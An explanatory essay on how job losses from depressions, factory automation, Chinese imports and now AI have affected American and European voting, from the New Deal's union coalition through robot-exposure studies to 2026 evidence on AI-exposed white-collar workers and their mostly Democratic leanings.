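In 1932 it was far from obvious that the Democrats would become the party of organised labour. The sociologist Barry Eidlin (2016) points out in *Why Is There No Labor Party in the United States* that much of the party leadership stood to the right of the Republican president, Herbert Hoover, and attacked him for spending too much. Roosevelt appealed to "the forgotten man at the bottom of the economic pyramid" but didn't mention unions or collective bargaining during the campaign. Al Smith, the party's candidate in 1928, accused him of setting class against class.

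Policy then tied workers to the Democratic Party. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, let them choose a union by ballot and required employers to bargain with it. Later that year John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, started what became the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO). Older unions had mostly recruited skilled workers by craft, but the CIO recruited everyone in an industry, including the unskilled. In 1937 it won recognition from General Motors and U.S. Steel. American union membership roughly tripled between 1933 and 1941.

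Unions had created a party in Britain, whereas in the United States a party already in government helped to create mass unions, which then campaigned for it. Roosevelt's New Deal coalition included union members, urban Catholic and Jewish voters, Black voters in the North and white Southerners. The Wagner Act excluded farm and domestic workers, a concession to white Southerners that left out a large share of the South's Black workers.

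The 1940 election was a good test of how firmly workers now supported the Democrats. Lewis, a Republican for most of his life, endorsed Roosevelt's Republican opponent and promised to resign from the CIO if Roosevelt won. Most industrial workers voted for Roosevelt anyway, and Lewis resigned.

### Why no labour party formed

Scholars have long attributed the lack of an American labour party to features of the country that rarely change. A presidency has only one winner, which discourages third parties. Americans supposedly had an individualist culture that made socialism seem foreign, and workers were divided by race, religion and skill. These obstacles existed, and Eidlin accepts that they made a labour party less likely, but he argues that they can't explain the timing.

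Eidlin compared the vote shares of independent left-wing parties, including farmers' parties, in the United States and Canada from 1867 to 2009. The two countries had similar levels of urbanisation, industrial employment and union membership before the Depression. The American share was higher before the First World War, but if culture and constitutions alone explained the difference between the countries, the Canadian share would have been higher throughout. The two countries diverged only in the 1930s, when support for these parties collapsed in the United States and rose sharply in Canada.

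He attributes the divergence to how governing parties responded to protest. Roosevelt offered farmers and workers enough to keep their support. His farm programme paid growers to limit production, and one federal official reported that a farmers' strike was failing largely because government wheat cheques had started to arrive. A Wisconsin farm leader who had once backed an independent party wrote in 1938 that farmers wouldn't "give up what they have, no matter how little it is". In Minnesota, the Farmer–Labor Party, which had won the governorship in 1930, merged with the Democrats in 1944.

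Canada's Conservative prime minister, R. B. Bennett, treated protest as a communist threat. His government jailed or deported organisers and sent unemployed men to remote camps. The Liberals largely ignored the protesters. Shut out by both parties, farmers, labour politicians and socialist intellectuals formed the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation at Calgary in 1932. It won power in Saskatchewan in 1944 and later became the New Democratic Party, though neither has governed nationally.

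Eidlin's data are hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies only on permanent national differences. They are weaker evidence that the governing parties' choices were decisive, because he compares only two countries, which diverged once. The electoral system may also have affected those choices. American primaries let union-backed candidates compete for a Democratic nomination, so labour could gain influence without a party of its own. Canada's disciplined parliamentary parties made this harder. Eidlin replies that the Canadian Liberals had absorbed left-wing challengers after the First World War under much the same rules. This is a fair point, but those challengers were less committed to socialism and probably easier to absorb.

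Joining the Democrats may have weakened American unions in the long run. Eidlin argues in *Class vs. Special Interest* that the unions entered politics as one interest group among many. Canadian unionisation rates had tracked American rates for decades, but the two diverged in the 1960s, and by 2015 Canada's rate was nearly three times as high.

### The automation scare

American unemployment averaged about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It settled at a higher level after each later recession, and reached 7% at one point in the early 1960s, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. Factories were installing automatic controls and offices were buying computers, so many people blamed automation. John F. Kennedy's 1961 speech proposing a Moon landing also included a plan to retrain several hundred thousand workers, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and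 Job Loss* (2014). The next year he called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge".

In March 1964 a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The memorandum concentrated on cybernation.

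The committee argued that most people depend on a job for the money to buy things. If machines can produce almost anything with very little labour, people without jobs can't buy what the machines make, and the lost sales put still more people out of work. The committee therefore proposed an adequate income for everyone "as a matter of right". It estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official count, and it expected no significant job creation by private firms in the years ahead.

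Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its fourteen members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the head of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. They concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but total unemployment depended mainly on whether demand grew fast enough to employ them elsewhere.

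Unemployment stays level when

growth in output = growth in the labour force + growth in output per worker.

From 1953 to 1960 the labour force grew by 1.5% a year and output by 2.4%. The commission calculated that unemployment would have stopped rising if output had grown by another 0.4 points a year, to 2.8%. This implies that output per worker was rising by about 1.3% a year, which is slow for a revolution in production. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

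This was close to a real test, because the two accounts predicted different effects from higher demand, and the committee's prediction failed within two years. But it tested only the machines of the time. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made this objection in December 1966 by imagining a commission on horses in 1907. Employment of horses had always grown, so the commission would have forecast more growth and recommended more spending on oats. Then came cars and tractors, and no amount of spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer thought the actual commission had avoided the question of how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, which in a democracy would increasingly depend on votes. If AI can do most tasks more cheaply than people, this objection will matter more than it did in 1966.

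### Why the scare faded

The public debate ended quickly. In autumn 1966 the economist Yale Brozen published an article titled "Automation: The Retreating Catastrophe". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) attributes the debate's end to falling unemployment, which reached 3.4% during the Vietnam War, and to the war and civil rights becoming the main political issues. Pay was also rising. According to Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do Not Cause Unemployment*, the median working-age man earned about a third more in 2007 than in 1964, and most of that gain came in the 1960s.

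Automation also did not divide the parties while people were still worried about it, so a voter who cared only about that issue would have had trouble choosing between them. The left-wing committee wanted a guaranteed income, and the commission recommended an income floor. Milton Friedman, a free-market economist who had advised the Republican Barry Goldwater, supported a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed an income floor for families with children in 1969, but the Senate never passed it.

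Most of the workers at greatest risk already voted Democratic. The committee noted that Black unemployment was regularly more than twice the white rate, and Black voters supported Johnson overwhelmingly in 1964. Union members also leaned heavily Democratic. These workers had little reason to leave the party, because a Democratic administration was offering them retraining and the Republicans weren't offering much more.

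American parties realigned over race in the 1960s. Goldwater voted against the Civil Rights Act in 1964, and that autumn he carried five states in the Deep South and lost nearly everywhere else.

### Why slumps mattered more than machines

The realignments of the 1890s and the 1930s both began in deep depressions, and each time the party in the White House took the blame. Of the lasting shifts in the national vote that Campbell lists, those of 1874, 1894 and 1930 each began the year after a financial crash, but the one that began in 1968 did not. Slumps don't always have this effect, since Campbell lists no shift for those of 1907 and 1920–21. With so few cases, we can say at most that a slump made an economic realignment much more likely.

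Heavy job losses without a national slump had much less effect. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope with it". Few groups of displaced workers have been so concentrated, but the mining districts mostly kept voting Democratic for decades. Lewis's union had accepted mechanisation in return for better pay and a fund for health care and pensions.

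Geographic concentration can both help and limit a new party. The Populists could carry whole states because their supporters lived close together, but this also left them with little support elsewhere, and the four states Weaver won had few electoral votes. Roosevelt's voters lived almost everywhere, so he could win nationally, but they had much less in common with one another and needed a president to unite them.

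In all three periods, existing parties took up at least some of the losers' demands, but other voters reacted differently each time. When the Democrats adopted silver in 1896, they gained farmers and drove away factory workers. Roosevelt helped both groups and lost mainly business owners and conservatives, who were fewer. Retraining programmes in the 1960s offended almost nobody, and no one changed party because of them. A party that takes up displaced workers' demands will therefore cause a realignment only if it gains or loses many voters by doing so.

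Machines may still have contributed to the realignment over race. The commission described how cotton pickers and harvesters pushed farmworkers, many of them Black, off the land and into the cities. Black workers who went north left states that kept them from voting for states where they could vote, which gave northern Democrats who needed their support more reason to back civil rights. The migration had begun long before the mechanical cotton picker, so the machine was only part of the cause, and hardly anyone in 1964 thought of civil rights as an automation issue.

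## Did robots and factory closures move workers to the right?

Automation worried people in the 1960s but didn't change how they voted. Between about 1980 and 2020 it was seldom an election issue, but it probably moved some workers to the right. Gallego and Kurer (2022) reviewed the research in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* and concluded that people who lose out to new technology turn against the political establishment and, above all, toward the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites. Competition from Chinese factories had a similar effect on many American voters. Most of the estimated shifts are a few percentage points or less, and researchers disagree about why these workers moved right instead of left.

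Computers and industrial robots were best at routine tasks, which follow fixed rules. Machine operators, assemblers and clerks on mid-level wages did most of this work. Their jobs became scarcer while well-paid professional jobs and low-paid service jobs grew, so total unemployment did not clearly rise. In Germany, for example, new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated. Most workers already in the factories kept their jobs, though often on lower pay, and the factories hired fewer young people.

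### How a shift-share design works

Simply comparing votes in places with many robots and places with few would be misleading. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and good times may also help mainstream parties. Strong local unions might encourage firms to automate and also affect how people vote.

Many researchers therefore use a shift-share design, which predicts how many robots a region received from national trends (the shifts) and the region's earlier mix of industries (the shares):

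exposure = *s*₁·*g*₁ + *s*₂·*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ·*g*ₙ,

where *s* is the share of the region's workers in each industry at the start, and *g* is the national increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry. Exposure here is a number of robots, not a share of tasks.

Suppose a country's carmakers add 10 robots per 1,000 workers, its food factories add 1 and its service firms add none. In Region A, 20% of workers made cars at the start and 10% made food, so its exposure is 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.1 robots per 1,000 workers. In Region B, 2% made cars and 20% made food, so its exposure is 0.02 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.4. If the radical right then gains 3.0 points in Region A and 1.3 in Region B, each additional robot per 1,000 workers is associated with one extra point, because Region A's exposure is 1.7 higher and the gain there is 1.7 points larger. Real studies make this comparison across hundreds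 of places and adjust for other differences between them.

Researchers use the earlier mix of industries because robots may have changed the later mix. They often add an instrument, something that affects robot adoption but should have no other connection with the vote. For a French region, this could be how quickly the same industries bought robots in other countries, since French politics is unlikely to have influenced those purchases.

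More than 70% of the robots in the standard data are in the car industry, so a study of robots is largely a study of places that make cars. Regions that made cars in 1990 may have been moving right for other reasons, in which case researchers would wrongly attribute the shift to robots.

### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) applied the design to 83 elections in 14 western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. It estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in a region's exposure, a fairly typical difference, raised the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7%, by 1.8 percentage points.

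Regional figures can't show which people in a region changed their votes, and people's current jobs can be a misleading measure of their exposure to robots. A former car welder who now cleans a restaurant, for example, would seem to be safe from them. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, instead estimated what job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived.

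To build their measure, they first used employment records from the early 1990s to predict a person's chance of working in each occupation, given age, gender, education and region. They then multiplied each chance by a score for how easily machines could do that job, and added up the results. A man with a 40% chance of a job scored at 0.9 and a 60% chance of a job scored at 0.3 would get 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. Finally, they multiplied this total by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country.

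Across 13 countries between 1999 and 2015, people with higher exposure scores were more likely to vote for the radical right. The gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure was 3.5 percentage points, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' own university. That is large relative to average support of about 5%, but the great majority of highly exposed people still voted for someone else.

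Less educated men tend to score high on this measure, and they may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In the 2019 version, the researchers compared people in the same occupational class with similar values, and the estimated effect fell by about a quarter but remained clear. In 2021 they adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and globalisation, and the link remained. These adjustments may hide part of the true effect, since losing the prospect of a good job can change a person's values.

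Im and co-authors (2019) found a link between automation risk and radical-right voting in eleven western European countries among people who were "just about managing" on their income, but not among those already finding it difficult to get by. Their survey data don't follow the same people over time, so they can't show whether anyone switched parties.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win in 2016. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the increase in robots between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012. Their estimates depend heavily on which other factors they account for.

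| Adjustments | Republican gain per extra robot per 1,000 workers (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.02 |
| Population, unemployment, demographics and types of industry | 1.16 |
| The same, plus Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs | 1.24 |
| The same, comparing only counties in the same state | 0.55 |
| The same, using each area's 1980 industries as an instrument | 1.31 |

Controlling for Chinese imports hardly changed the estimated effect of robots, so it is probably not just a trade effect. Comparing counties only with others in the same state cut the estimate by more than half. Frey and colleagues also tried a second instrument based on European robot adoption, but with every adjustment included it was too weak to be informative, giving an estimate of 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9.

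They then used the 1.31 figure to calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had grown by 95% less. This result is fragile because she wins Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With the 0.55 estimate, she gains only Michigan, and Trump still wins by 290 electoral votes to 248. The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the economy or the campaign would have been different.

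Displaced workers alone could not account for an effect this large. Anelli and colleagues cite research finding that each additional robot in an American labour market reduced employment there by about six workers. One extra robot per 1,000 workers would then eliminate about 6 jobs per 1,000, but on the 1.31 estimate it moved about 13 votes per 1,000 to Trump. Even if every displaced worker had switched to him, more than half of those votes would have come from other people. Either many people who still had work reacted to what was happening around them, or the estimate is too high.

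### Chinese imports and closed factories

Chinese competition hit American factories more suddenly. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Areas that made competing goods lost more jobs, and some people who lost them stopped looking for work. In *Importing Political Polarization*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied the political effects with a shift-share design that uses import growth instead of robots. They counted only the growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, because American demand for imports could itself be linked to politics.

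In every congressional election from 2010 to 2016, districts with greater exposure to Chinese imports were more likely to elect a Republican, usually a conservative one. More exposed counties also moved towards the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2016. However, the net effect on the Republican share of the congressional vote was small, and in some years negative.

Republicans could win more seats without many more votes because they gained in competitive districts, while Democrats gained in districts that weren't close. Suppose the Republican share rises from 49% to 51% in one district and falls from 30% to 27% in another of the same size. Republicans then win an extra seat despite losing votes overall.

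The direction voters moved depended on race. Among counties that faced more imports, mostly white ones became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with nonwhite majorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats did worse in both. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data like this raises the risk of a false positive, and they call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive". If the pattern is real, whether losing factory work pushes people to the right depends partly on which party they already see as being on their side.

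The effects of robots are hard to separate from those of trade. It helps that places with many robots and places with heavy Chinese competition overlap only partly, and Anelli and colleagues found that the robot effect in Europe remained after adjusting for Chinese imports. But a firm may buy robots because Chinese rivals are undercutting its prices. In that case, robots and Chinese competition both caused the job losses, and no adjustment can cleanly separate their effects.

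### Why didn't they turn left?

Anelli and colleagues found in 2019 that exposure to robots reduced support for both the pro-market right and the pro-trade left, which includes most mainstream left-wing parties. It produced no clear gain for left-wing parties that favour protection, even though people who lose income might be expected to want more redistribution. The radical right often doesn't offer redistribution, and its parties are less left-wing on economics in western Europe than in eastern Europe, according to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*.

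Jane Gingrich (2019) found that workers in routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right but also more likely to vote for the mainstream left, so not all of them had abandoned it. Several studies found that automation risk increases support for redistribution, while a Spanish study found no connection.

For workers who did move right, economic issues may have become less important relative to cultural ones. Lost status, misplaced blame and changes in the left could all have contributed.

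#### Lost status

Redistribution can replace lost income, but it can't easily restore the status that came with a skilled factory job. Thomas Kurer (2020) tested the importance of status by following the same people over time in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Routine workers who kept their threatened jobs were especially likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to stop voting. This fits the finding by Im and co-authors that the link between threatened jobs and right-wing populist voting was limited to people who were just getting by, and suggests that fear of decline matters more than hardship.

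Gingrich also found that workers at high risk were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with generous early retirement or strict job protection than elsewhere. We would expect this if status mattered more than money, but the evidence is weak because countries differ in many other ways, and governments may have introduced these protections where discontent was already high.

Kurer found that the routine workers who moved to the radical right mostly still had jobs, as did the workers who built Britain's Labour Party. Mass layoffs could therefore reduce turnout more than they help any party, which is a problem for forecasts based on the number of unemployed people.

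#### Misplaced blame

Nicole Wu (2022) argues that workers blame foreigners for losses that machines caused. She found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation felt less secure and were more opposed to free trade and immigration, but their views on spending on technology did not differ from other people's. Politicians can campaign much more easily against trade and immigration, where there are obvious opponents and simple remedies such as tariffs and border controls, than against a gradual change in factory equipment.

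Experiments provide some support. In one, people chose to lay off more immigrant workers when a company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was merely restructuring. In another, people became more supportive of protectionism after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to technology. But in a third, telling people about the risk of automation didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

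Americans were also aware of technology's role in job loss. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 35% of unemployed people who could work gave technology as a reason for not having a job, slightly more than the 32% who named jobs going overseas. Workers who blamed trade may also have been partly right, because many routine jobs are easy both to automate and to move abroad. The evidence better supports the claim that politicians gave workers more opportunity to vote against trade and immigration than against automation.

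#### A different left

Meanwhile, the makeup of left-wing parties' voters had changed. In *Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right* (2022), Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty examined more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1950s and 1960s, people with less education and lower incomes tended to support social democratic and similar parties. By the 2010s, voters with more education favoured the left, while people with high incomes still favoured the right. Green parties sped up this change by attracting educated voters, and anti-immigration parties did so by attracting less educated ones.

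Mainstream left-wing parties had also moved closer to the right on economics. This helped them win over teachers, social workers and other professionals who liked their liberal cultural positions, but it gave factory workers less reason to support them. If two parties offer much the same taxes and benefits, even someone who cares mainly about economics has to choose between them on another issue.

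Weaker unions probably made it easier for workers to leave left-wing parties. Piero Stanig told PsyPost that he and his co-authors suspected union decline was part of the reason economic distress had helped the right. Later research by Anelli and co-authors, covering 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved from heavily unionised industries to others. Robots therefore seem to have weakened the organisations that once connected workers to left-wing parties, but further evidence is needed to show that this changed how they voted.

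### Could culture explain it instead?

Educated voters were already moving left by the 1970s, when industrial robots were still rare, so automation can't have started the shift. Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty link it to a growing division between parties over social and cultural questions, such as immigration and the environment.

Immigration can also move votes without any economic shock. Equitable Growth describes research that compared otherwise similar places with and without refugees and attributed their political differences to the refugees' presence.

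Culture and economics are hard to separate. In the American data, the same imports seem to have helped conservatives in white areas and liberals elsewhere, so identity affected how people responded to an economic loss. Anelli and colleagues likewise found that automation interacted with cultural attitudes, and Stanig describes automation as one of several causes of the radical right's rise. The evidence supports the claim that robots contributed to that rise, but not that they explain it.

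These studies also cannot show how much of a party's national growth came from automation. Anelli and colleagues compare people and regions within the same country and election. This can show that workers more exposed to automation moved further right than others, but it leaves out anything that moved the whole country. If a scandal raised the radical right's vote by five points everywhere, their method would not detect it.

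### Workers who gained

More people gained from digital technology than lost, at least before the recent growth of AI. Gallego and Kurer call them "ordinary winners", meaning employees whose pay rose gradually because computers made them more productive, as distinct from the founders of technology companies. With a co-author, they found that such pay rises made British workers more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when the centre-right was in power. In the United States, by contrast, the winners have increasingly supported the Democrats.

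A survey by David Broockman and co-authors found that American technology entrepreneurs were very liberal on social issues but opposed business regulation. They supported the Democrats without much enthusiasm. Their influence gives the party a reason to move away from the regulation that many of its other voters want.

Automation can also change a region's politics by changing who lives and works there. German regions that adopted more robots or invested more in computers lost manufacturing and routine jobs but gained even more service and professional jobs. People in many of the growing occupations tend to hold liberal cultural views, so the overall effect may have helped parties such as the Greens. That would be consistent with the finding that displaced workers moved right, because a region can become more left-wing even if its factory workers are angrier, as long as there are fewer of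 them.

Gallego and Kurer conclude that technological change may cause less of a backlash than people expect but still contribute to a realignment. The balance between the two depends on how many people lose out. Early studies of AI have mostly measured hiring. For example, *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) links growth in AI jobs to Democratic gains in the 2024 presidential election.

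## Who is losing work to AI, and how do they vote?

Industrial robots did routine factory work, while AI is best at office tasks such as writing, coding and analysis. In the United States, the workers most exposed to AI tend to have degrees, live in or near big cities and vote Democratic. There is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations. It is less clear how much of this AI has caused, and some studies find no effect on employment.

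### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers build an exposure score by rating the tasks in each occupation and averaging the ratings. Chakravorti's research centre at Tufts combined three earlier exposure scores for its American AI Jobs Risk Index, which appeared in March 2026 in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* The most heavily weighted score measures whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The others measure how well machine learning suits each task and how far AI has advanced in the abilities a job requires.

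Suppose a bookkeeper does ten equally important tasks and a language model could halve the time for eight of them, which gives her job 0.8 on the most heavily weighted score. Suppose it also gets 0.6 for machine learning and 0.5 for abilities. With Digital Planet's weights, her exposure is

(0.75 × 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 + 0.59 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67.

A place's score is the average of its workers' scores. Chief executives score 0.63, and Abilene, Texas, has 50 of them, so they add 31.5 to the city's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5. Dividing that by Abilene's 63,940 workers gives a score of 0.50, but this doesn't mean that half the city's jobs will disappear.

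The scores leave out how much customers will buy. AI might let a firm's two bookkeepers handle 40 clients each instead of 20. The firm then needs only one bookkeeper if it still has 40 clients, but both if lower prices bring in 80. Digital Planet expects the first outcome to be common, and argues that the jobs AI helps with most are often the ones most at risk. The scores also don't account for laws that require a human to sign off on work, or for employers who are slow to adopt new software.

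According to *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Brookings based its exposure score on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and counted full automation twice as heavily as collaboration between a person and the AI. This avoids guessing what AI could do, but Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the score may overstate their exposure compared with that of people who use other tools.

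The Tufts figure of 9.3 million vulnerable jobs, out of 151 million, is a forecast. Digital Planet started from how often people already use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for each kind of work, and assumed that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated. It then projected every task forward along the same S-shaped curve, so that a task that is 1% automated now ends up 60% automated, and one at 10% ends up at 94%. It converted lost tasks into lost jobs using the relationship between the two in recent decades. It reduced the losses for physical jobs and set them to zero for legislators, whose jobs don't depend on the market.

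The result depends heavily on how far the tasks move along the curve. Digital Planet says the forecast covers the next two to five years, but its methodology has no fixed way to convert distance along the curve into years. The estimate is 2.7 million jobs lost with slower adoption and 19.5 million with faster adoption. For 33 occupations with 4.9 million workers, the projected loss ranges from under 10% to over 40%. Digital Planet also deliberately excluded jobs that AI creates, so even an accurate figure would not be the net loss.

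### What has happened to jobs so far

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to the newest estimate, from November 2026 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

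This is only weak evidence that AI caused the change. The gap between employment and its earlier trend could reflect anything that has changed since 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. White-collar employment also began falling only five months after ChatGPT came out, when very few firms could have replaced anyone with it.

Their figures on job advertisements are more specific. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. AI is an obvious explanation, but pandemic over-hiring could be another, because technology companies did much of it and also use a lot of AI. RAISE US isn't neutral either. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic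 and the OpenAI Foundation. However, AI companies could have reasons both to exaggerate job losses and to play them down.

#### Recent graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in September, linked degree records to employment and earnings records. The researchers ranked college majors by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs were to AI, then compared classes that graduated before and after ChatGPT's release. In the most exposed majors, the share of graduates who found work straight away fell by 5 percentage points, earnings fell by 13%, and more graduates went to work in shops, hotels and restaurants. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compared the effect on computer science graduates to that of leaving college in a major recession.

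A general slowdown doesn't explain the difference between majors well, since it would have hurt other graduates too. A slump in technology hiring is harder to rule out. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that earnings in the most exposed majors were already weakening before ChatGPT, and that the study can't separate AI from other causes. He still thinks it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse. Smith (2026), in the Dallas Fed article *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, similarly argues that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

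The main evidence against a large effect came out the same month. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. A broader rate, which included people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, was nearly two points higher but also showed no significant increase.

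Both studies could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, but she earns less. The damage may also be too concentrated to show up in a survey of all graduates. If the most exposed tenth of graduates are 5 percentage points less likely to find work and nobody else is affected, employment among all graduates falls by only half a point. Fairlie and Wu provide good evidence against mass graduate unemployment, but much weaker evidence against serious losses in particular fields.

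#### Pay or jobs?

AI may be holding down pay rather than eliminating jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations where people used Claude heavily, but the study detected no effect on employment. The effect on wages was larger than average for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for top earners.

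Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found nearly the opposite, with jobs disappearing while pay hardly changed. They used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. For example, if young people's employment had grown by 5% in the less exposed occupations, it would have shrunk by about 12% in the exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. Edlich and Slok's totals for whole occupations could easily miss a fall among people in their early twenties, but that doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about pay.

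The payroll study offers the strongest evidence in this research linking the change to AI. It adjusts for changes at each firm, so a company that cut jobs across the board because of interest rates wouldn't produce the result. Excluding technology firms made little difference, and neither did excluding jobs that people can do remotely. The fall was mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helps people do them. Interest rates could still be partly responsible if they led firms to cancel new projects and the junior jobs that came with them. The data are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

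### Where exposed workers live and vote

Digital Planet expects the information industry to lose 18% of its jobs, finance 16.5% and professional services 15.6%, compared with 4.3% in manufacturing and 0.6% in hotels and restaurants. The most vulnerable industries cluster in the same places. The metropolitan areas that could lose the largest share of their jobs include San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle, along with university towns such as Boulder and Ithaca. New York could lose the most jobs, more than 600,000. Angelo reports that these big knowledge centres face 3.5 times the job losses of traditional manufacturing regions.

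Brookings found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, when Kamala Harris won only about one county in seven nationally. Those 62 counties contain three-quarters of the 100 counties' combined population. Brookings' researchers attribute this to what they call occupational sorting (Bove, 2026, *AI is primarily a blue state problem*). Office jobs cluster in cities, and cities vote Democratic, so the vote need not have anything to do with AI.

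County results can't show how exposed individuals voted. But the Brookings researchers cite a separate study that found Democrats more likely than Republicans to hold exposed jobs, so the pattern also appears among individuals.

#### Are these places competitive?

Chakravorti estimates that one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs are in swing states, according to Angelo. That is about 1.5 million jobs, far more than the votes that decided those states in 2024. But the seven states usually counted as swing states that year have about 18% of the US population, so vulnerable jobs are, if anything, slightly less common there than elsewhere. Many of the most exposed workers live in states that Democrats win easily, such as California, Massachusetts and New York.

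| Kind of place | Examples | 2024 presidential vote | Where a shift would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large coastal cities | Manhattan, San Francisco, Seattle | Safely Democratic | Democratic primaries |
| Swing-state suburbs | Bucks County, Pennsylvania; Maricopa County, Arizona | Close, with Trump ahead | General elections at every level |
| Swing-state university towns | Madison, Ann Arbor, Durham | Heavily Democratic, in states that Trump won narrowly | Statewide elections |

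The suburbs fit the "Wired Belt" argument best. Arizona and Georgia are both among the 15 most exposed states in Brookings' ranking. Angelo's list of contested places includes Gwinnett County, outside Atlanta. Harris won the county comfortably, but shifts there could still matter because the statewide total decides who wins Georgia in a presidential election. Madison could matter in Wisconsin in the same way, even though no Republican is likely to win the city. A Democrat there who stays home reduces the party's margin by one vote, and one who votes Republican reduces it by two.

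Many Wired Belt voters lean Democratic but moved to the right in 2024, which suggests that either party could appeal to them. Most of the country also moved right that year, so the shift isn't evidence that AI changed how they voted.

In safely Democratic cities, discontent would have to show up in primaries. Lichtenberg thinks it already has. In June 2026, candidates endorsed by New York's mayor, the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani, beat Democratic incumbents in several congressional districts. Between 14% and 19% of Manhattan's workers are in occupations where AI already does some of the tasks, and Lichtenberg argues that frightened professionals are a large part of Mamdani's coalition. But he has no data on how exposed workers voted, and New Yorkers had other reasons to support Mamdani's allies, including rent.

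### How they differ from displaced factory workers

Earlier automation mainly disrupted the work of less-educated, lower-wage people, according to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*. A decade ago, the economist Jed Kolko linked anxiety about manufacturing jobs to the politics of Republican counties. AI exposure is more common among graduates, who backed Harris by about 57% to 41% in 2024, nearly the reverse of the vote among people without degrees. Meanwhile, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline, listed in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, described one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees.

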